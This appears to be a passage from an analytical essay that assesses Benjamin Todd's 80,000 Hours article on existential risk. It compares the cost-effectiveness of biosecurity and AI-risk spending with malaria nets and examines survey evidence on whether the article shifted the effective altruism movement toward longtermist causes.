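Lewis wrote the model for people who hold a person-affecting view, according to which an act is good or bad only through its effects on particular people. Such people often dismiss existential risk because they see little or no value in creating happy people. Lewis's answer is that extinction would also kill billions of people who already exist. How well this answer works depends on the version of the view:

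- Some people count only those who exist now. They have to accept the correction for ageing, and the value of their efforts falls with every decade the danger is away.
- Others count everyone who will exist regardless of what anyone does now. For them, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong. But as Carl Shulman commented, small changes today alter which people are conceived later, so this view can't be about particular future individuals. It has to be about the size of the future population, or about whoever takes each person's place.
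- An asymmetric view counts future misery as bad but doesn't count future happiness as good. One commenter argued that someone fully committed to this should want extinction, because it would end all future suffering.
- An Epicurean view, which RandomEA lists among the reasons to prefer other causes, holds that a premature death isn't bad for the person who dies, apart from any suffering it involves. The near-term case fails on this view, and so does most of the case for malaria nets.

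80,000 Hours doesn't find person-affecting views compelling. It accepts that someone might reasonably work on global health or mental health instead if they see no large obligation to future generations and also think the risks are hard to reduce.

### The price of biosecurity

Thorstad criticised long-term estimates using the example of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. The original figures come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). The programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the programme would cut the risk of extinction by only 1% in relative terms, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would plan for medical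 countermeasures.

They estimated that risk in three ways. They also repeated their calculation with benefits discounted by 1% or 5% a year. This nearly removes the distant future from the calculation but still gives some weight to people born in the next few decades.

| Basis for the risk estimate | Biological extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life, 1% discount | Cost per year of life, 5% discount |
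|---|---|---|---|
| The 2008 Oxford conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries typically accept costs below $100,000 per year of healthy life. The programme meets this standard only in the first row. Its cost and the relative cut in risk are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the size of the risk.

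The programme's cost matters more than the risk estimate in a comparison with malaria nets. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is higher than any risk in the table, but even at that risk, using Todd's population figure, the programme would save about 3.3 million present lives at $75,000 each. To match nets at $7,500, the chance of biological extinction would have to be one in three, which is higher than any believable estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected that cheaper ways to reduce the risk exist, and biosecurity can beat malaria nets only if someone finds them.

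### Two different standards

In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, an AI safety researcher argues that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of a biological one within a reader's lifetime are enough to justify effective altruism's practical advice, without appealing to future generations. Such probabilities can justify government action, but they can't establish that a donor should prefer this work to malaria nets, because that depends on how much it costs to reduce the risks.

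Shulman and Thornley argue only for the weaker conclusion. They propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and test it the way US agencies test road safety rules. The programme would cost up to $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the decade's risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save at least 181,500 Americans. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more, so the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. Of that, $517 billion goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only they count.

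They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. The programme would also save people in other countries, and counting them gives a cost per life that can be set beside the other estimates:

| Estimate | Money | Fall in risk, percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, June 2018 text | $10 billion | 1 | $100 |
| 80,000 Hours, last version | $100 billion | 1 | $1,000 |
| GiveWell on malaria nets, 2017 to 2020 | | | $2,331 to $7,500 |
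| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | $400 billion | 0.5 | up to $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | $400 billion | 0.1 | up to $80,000 |
| Lewis | $1 billion | 0.0001 | $100,000 to $300,000 |

A programme can easily pass the government's test and still save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets, because the US government will pay millions of dollars to save an American, while GiveWell's charities save people elsewhere for thousands.

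The result of the government's test depends heavily on the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme breaks even if it removes about a thirtieth of that risk. If the risk were only 0.1%, the programme would have to remove more than half of it. Their case for the pandemic measures doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting their frequency by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

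Those measures make up most of the programme's budget. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. To save lives as cheaply as malaria nets did in 2017 or 2020, this $10 billion would have to lower the decade's risk by about 0.03 to 0.045 percentage points, or roughly 3% to 4% of the risk from AI. Todd's near-term claim is most plausible for AI, because the spending is small and the risk is large, but Shulman and Thornley estimate the programme's effect only as a whole.

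## Did the article draw people into work on existential risk?

Todd wrote the article for people choosing a career, and 80,000 Hours built the page to stay in contact with them. The introduction offers one-on-one support to anyone who wants to work on these risks. The article ends with links to a guide to careers that reduce them and to an application for advising, in which staff discuss a reader's plans. Readers who join the newsletter get a free book, which is *The Precipice* in the offer near the top of the page and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in the one at the bottom.

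Todd also encourages readers to recruit others. He thinks someone who spent a year on one-on-one outreach might find one other person with relevant expertise. He counts this as an annual return of about 100%, since two people would then be working on the problem instead of one. This estimate assumes that the recruit is as useful as the recruiter, stays in the field and would not have joined anyway.

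The last assumption matters a lot. In its *Annual Review* for 2018, 80,000 Hours calculated that each large career change, or an equivalent number of smaller ones, had taken 0.45 years of staff time. It valued such a change at a year or more of extra work on a top problem, after allowing for what people would have done otherwise. By this estimate, a year of staff time produced at least 2.2 years of extra work. That is a good return, but much less than a whole new career.

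### Who came across it

People already in the effective altruism movement heard about the article quickly. The EA Newsletter (2018) recommended it to 50,395 subscribers on 9 January, second in a list of five readings. In April, 80,000 Hours listed it on the Effective Altruism Forum among 32 new pieces, 20 of them podcast episodes. These readers already knew about effective altruism, so the article could change their priorities but could hardly introduce them to the movement.

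The article later became course reading. *Our final century?*, part of an introductory course on the Forum, assigns 10 minutes of it alongside 35 minutes of *The Precipice*. The assigned part ends at the heading about the total risk of extinction, so it covers nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI, but not Todd's case for putting these risks first or the invitations at the end. The EA Handbook's *More to explore on 'Our Final Century'* (2022) adds criticism of the field, including a critical review of *The Precipice*. Another Forum list, *EA reading list*, puts Todd's article under further reading, below *The Precipice*.

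It is unclear how many people read the article. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) gives yearly view counts for eight introductory articles, from about 16,000 to 177,000, but not for Todd's. The charity's profile of AI risk at the time may be a better comparison, because it covered a similar subject and ended with a similar offer of help. Each month, the profile had about 3,000 unique views and produced one or two very promising applicants for advising. 80,000 Hours expected about 20% of the people it advised to make a substantial career change within 18 months. If Todd's article did as well as the profile, it led to between two and five such changes a year.

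### What 80,000 Hours measured

80,000 Hours tracks its influence by counting "plan changes". It records one when someone says they changed their career plans because of the charity and expect to do more good as a result. Staff then rate the change by how much extra good they expect from it. The ratings were originally 0.1, 1 and 10, and the charity added 100 and 1,000 in 2017.

Todd (2017) explained in *80,000 Hours annual review released* that a typical change rated 1 is a pledge to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities, made because of 80,000 Hours. A 10 is a change that the staff would trade for ten of those, and it usually means entering a field that 80,000 Hours recommends. Of the people whose changes earned a 10 in 2017, about 40% had started to have an impact. Another 30% had reached a milestone, such as starting graduate school, and the remaining 30% had not got that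 far.

The ratings are supposed to exclude whatever would have happened without 80,000 Hours, but a reader on the Forum doubted that they did. The reader argued that when someone takes a job at an effective altruist organisation, the gain is only the difference between that person and the next-best applicant. Todd replied that staff subtract their best guess of what would have happened otherwise, and that these organisations had said in a survey that they valued extra staff highly even allowing for replacements. 80,000 Hours also asked outsiders to value most of its ten biggest successes. Still, the ordinary ratings are 80,000 Hours' judgements of its own work, and it used them to raise money.

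These are the totals from the 2018 review:

| New plan changes | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2013 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 10 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| Rated 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

A year earlier, before it separated out the larger changes, 80,000 Hours had given the 2016 figure as 19. It reported a rise to 50 in 2017, with people moving mainly into AI safety, other AI jobs and effective altruist organisations. Some went into biosecurity or took high-earning jobs to fund donations.

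The article could have contributed very little to that rise. The reporting year ended in November 2017, about a month after publication, and people took about two years on average between first using the website and making a change rated 10. A much more likely cause is that 80,000 Hours stopped giving workshops early in 2017 and moved its staff to one-on-one advice.

The 2018 figures are also too early. Most people who changed plans that year had probably discovered 80,000 Hours before Todd's article existed, so most of its effect would have appeared from late 2019 onwards. Even later totals couldn't show how large that effect was, because they cover everything the organisation does. 80,000 Hours might learn more from its own records, because in 2017 it began linking individual users' activity on the site to their later plan changes.

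The three success stories that 80,000 Hours chose to publish in its 2018 review describe influences other than Todd's article. Cassidy, a doctor who moved into biosecurity research, found the charity's profile of medical careers through Google. Michael Page left law after reading its article on talent gaps, and went on to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Cullen was considering corporate law and other legal work until an adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions. Three stories can't rule out that Todd's article persuaded other people.

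They also show how much depended on personal contact. 80,000 Hours found its articles, advice and community connections "difficult to disentangle", but concluded that online content alone was not enough to produce the larger changes. Articles mattered mainly because they brought in people to advise. In 2017, 132 of the 274 most promising applicants came through appeals on the website, compared with 62 from effective altruism conferences.

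By early 2018, when the newsletter recommended Todd's article, advisers already had more applicants than they could handle. 80,000 Hours closed applications and started a waiting list. Over the year, 3,800 people joined the list, about 10% of whom were the kind of applicant the charity most wanted. Staff advised 217 people that year. A reader persuaded by the article in 2018 would probably have ended up on the waiting list. Extra readers could give the advisers a better choice of people, but could hardly increase the number they advised.

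### A movement that was already shifting

In January 2022 Todd called the article "impactful" because it had been 80,000 Hours' main piece in favour of focusing on existential risk while the effective altruism community moved significantly towards that view. He said 80,000 Hours was "likely one of the influences" on the move. The movement's own surveys support much of this modest claim.

80,000 Hours became a more important way into the effective altruism movement. In the 2017 community survey, 7.2% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours. The share was 12.8% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and 13.5% in Willem Sleegers and David Moss's *EA Survey 2022*. The share who called it important for getting involved rose from 50.7% in 2020 to 58% in 2022, a larger rise than for any other influence. But respondents could choose several influences, and on average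 they chose between three and four. Choosing 80,000 Hours also didn't mean that it had changed their minds about existential risk.

Sleegers and Moss asked how people had found 80,000 Hours, and the most common answer was that they had searched for something like "ethical careers". Someone searching for that would be more likely to find general career advice than an article about extinction. Among people who had first heard of the movement through an article on another site, Peter Singer's essay on famine was mentioned most often, 13 times. We can infer little about Todd's article from this, because the survey counted 80,000 Hours separately.

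Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk, so nearly a quarter of all respondents had made the second move. This is good evidence that the shift came partly from existing members changing their minds, and not only from new people with different views. The survey doesn't show when they changed their minds, and some must have done so before October 2017.

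In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss compared ratings of each cause from 2015 to 2022. The rating for global poverty fell but stayed near the top, while ratings for several existential risks rose. By 2022, 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one cause focused on the long-term future, and 47% gave it to at least one focused on the near term, with many giving it to both. Among the most involved members, 47% put only long-term causes at the top and 13% put only near-term ones there. Among less involved members, the figures were 26% for only long-term causes and 31% for only near-term ones.

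The timing of these changes gives little reason to think the article had a special effect. Ratings of AI risk rose steadily from 2019 to 2022, while ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security jumped between 2020 and 2022. Elsey and Moss suggest that Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and a wider effort within the movement to promote existential risk may explain the jumps. They also warn that different people answered the survey each year. AI was also advancing quickly. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT while the 2022 survey was under way.

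80,000 Hours was encouraging people to work on existential risk before the article could have had much effect. In December 2017, it claimed to have helped turn the community's attention towards the long-term future and to have made AI safety a common career choice. The article brought together a case that the organisation's advisers and other web pages were already making.

The charity's podcast is a strong rival explanation for the rise in recruitment through 80,000 Hours after the article was published. According to the charity, 25% of people who joined the movement in 2018 had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours, up from 9% of those who joined in 2016. 2018 was the article's first full year, but visits to the website didn't grow that year. Podcast subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000, and the average listener who started an episode heard more than half of it, even though many episodes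 lasted two or three hours. People also found the movement through other podcasts. Sleegers coded the shows named by respondents to the 2022 survey, and 63% of the mentions were of Sam Harris's.

Money from large donors supported nearly all of this. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the movement, provided half of what 80,000 Hours raised in 2017. In January 2020 it gave $38,350 to promote Ord's book, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Support for The Precipice*. A commenter on the 2022 survey counted at least $211 million in Open Philanthropy grants for growing the longtermist part of the movement, although some of that money came too late in 2022 to affect that year's answers. The commenter suspected that such spending also influenced who took the survey, since people who mainly donate to global health may spend less time where the organisers advertised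 it.

The article probably persuaded some readers and sent some of them to advisers. It was widely available, made a direct case for changing careers, and gave readers next steps. Todd's claim that it was the charity's main written argument during the shift is believable. But the shift had other causes that are easier to see in the data, and nothing published suggests that the shift would have been noticeably smaller without the article.

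### What took its place

In a box near the top of the last version, before Todd's argument begins, 80,000 Hours recommends two podcast interviews with Ord, which it calls "at least as good" as the article and "maybe better". Todd had already been directing readers elsewhere. The near-term argument also had a newer version, in an October 2021 interview with Carl Shulman on the 80,000 Hours podcast about the "common-sense case" for existential risk work.

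In February 2022, 80,000 Hours posted *Three minute action to help 80,000 Hours grow*, which asked Forum users to get friends to join the charity's newsletter. New subscribers could choose a free book, either *The Precipice*, the charity's own career guide or an introduction to effective altruism. Anyone who came to the subject through Todd's article could soon have Ord's much longer treatment in the post, which makes it even harder to tell which of the two persuaded them.

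On 25 August 2022, less than three months after the last listed update to Todd's article, 80,000 Hours published *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a long profile of a risk that Todd had covered in a few paragraphs. By March 2025 the charity was shifting its whole strategy further towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. By 2026 it ranked the risks from AI first among the world's problems. Todd had opened with Einstein's warning about the atomic bomb and discussed AI later. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the same website, starts with the plough and the steam engine and treats AI as the next technology on that scale.
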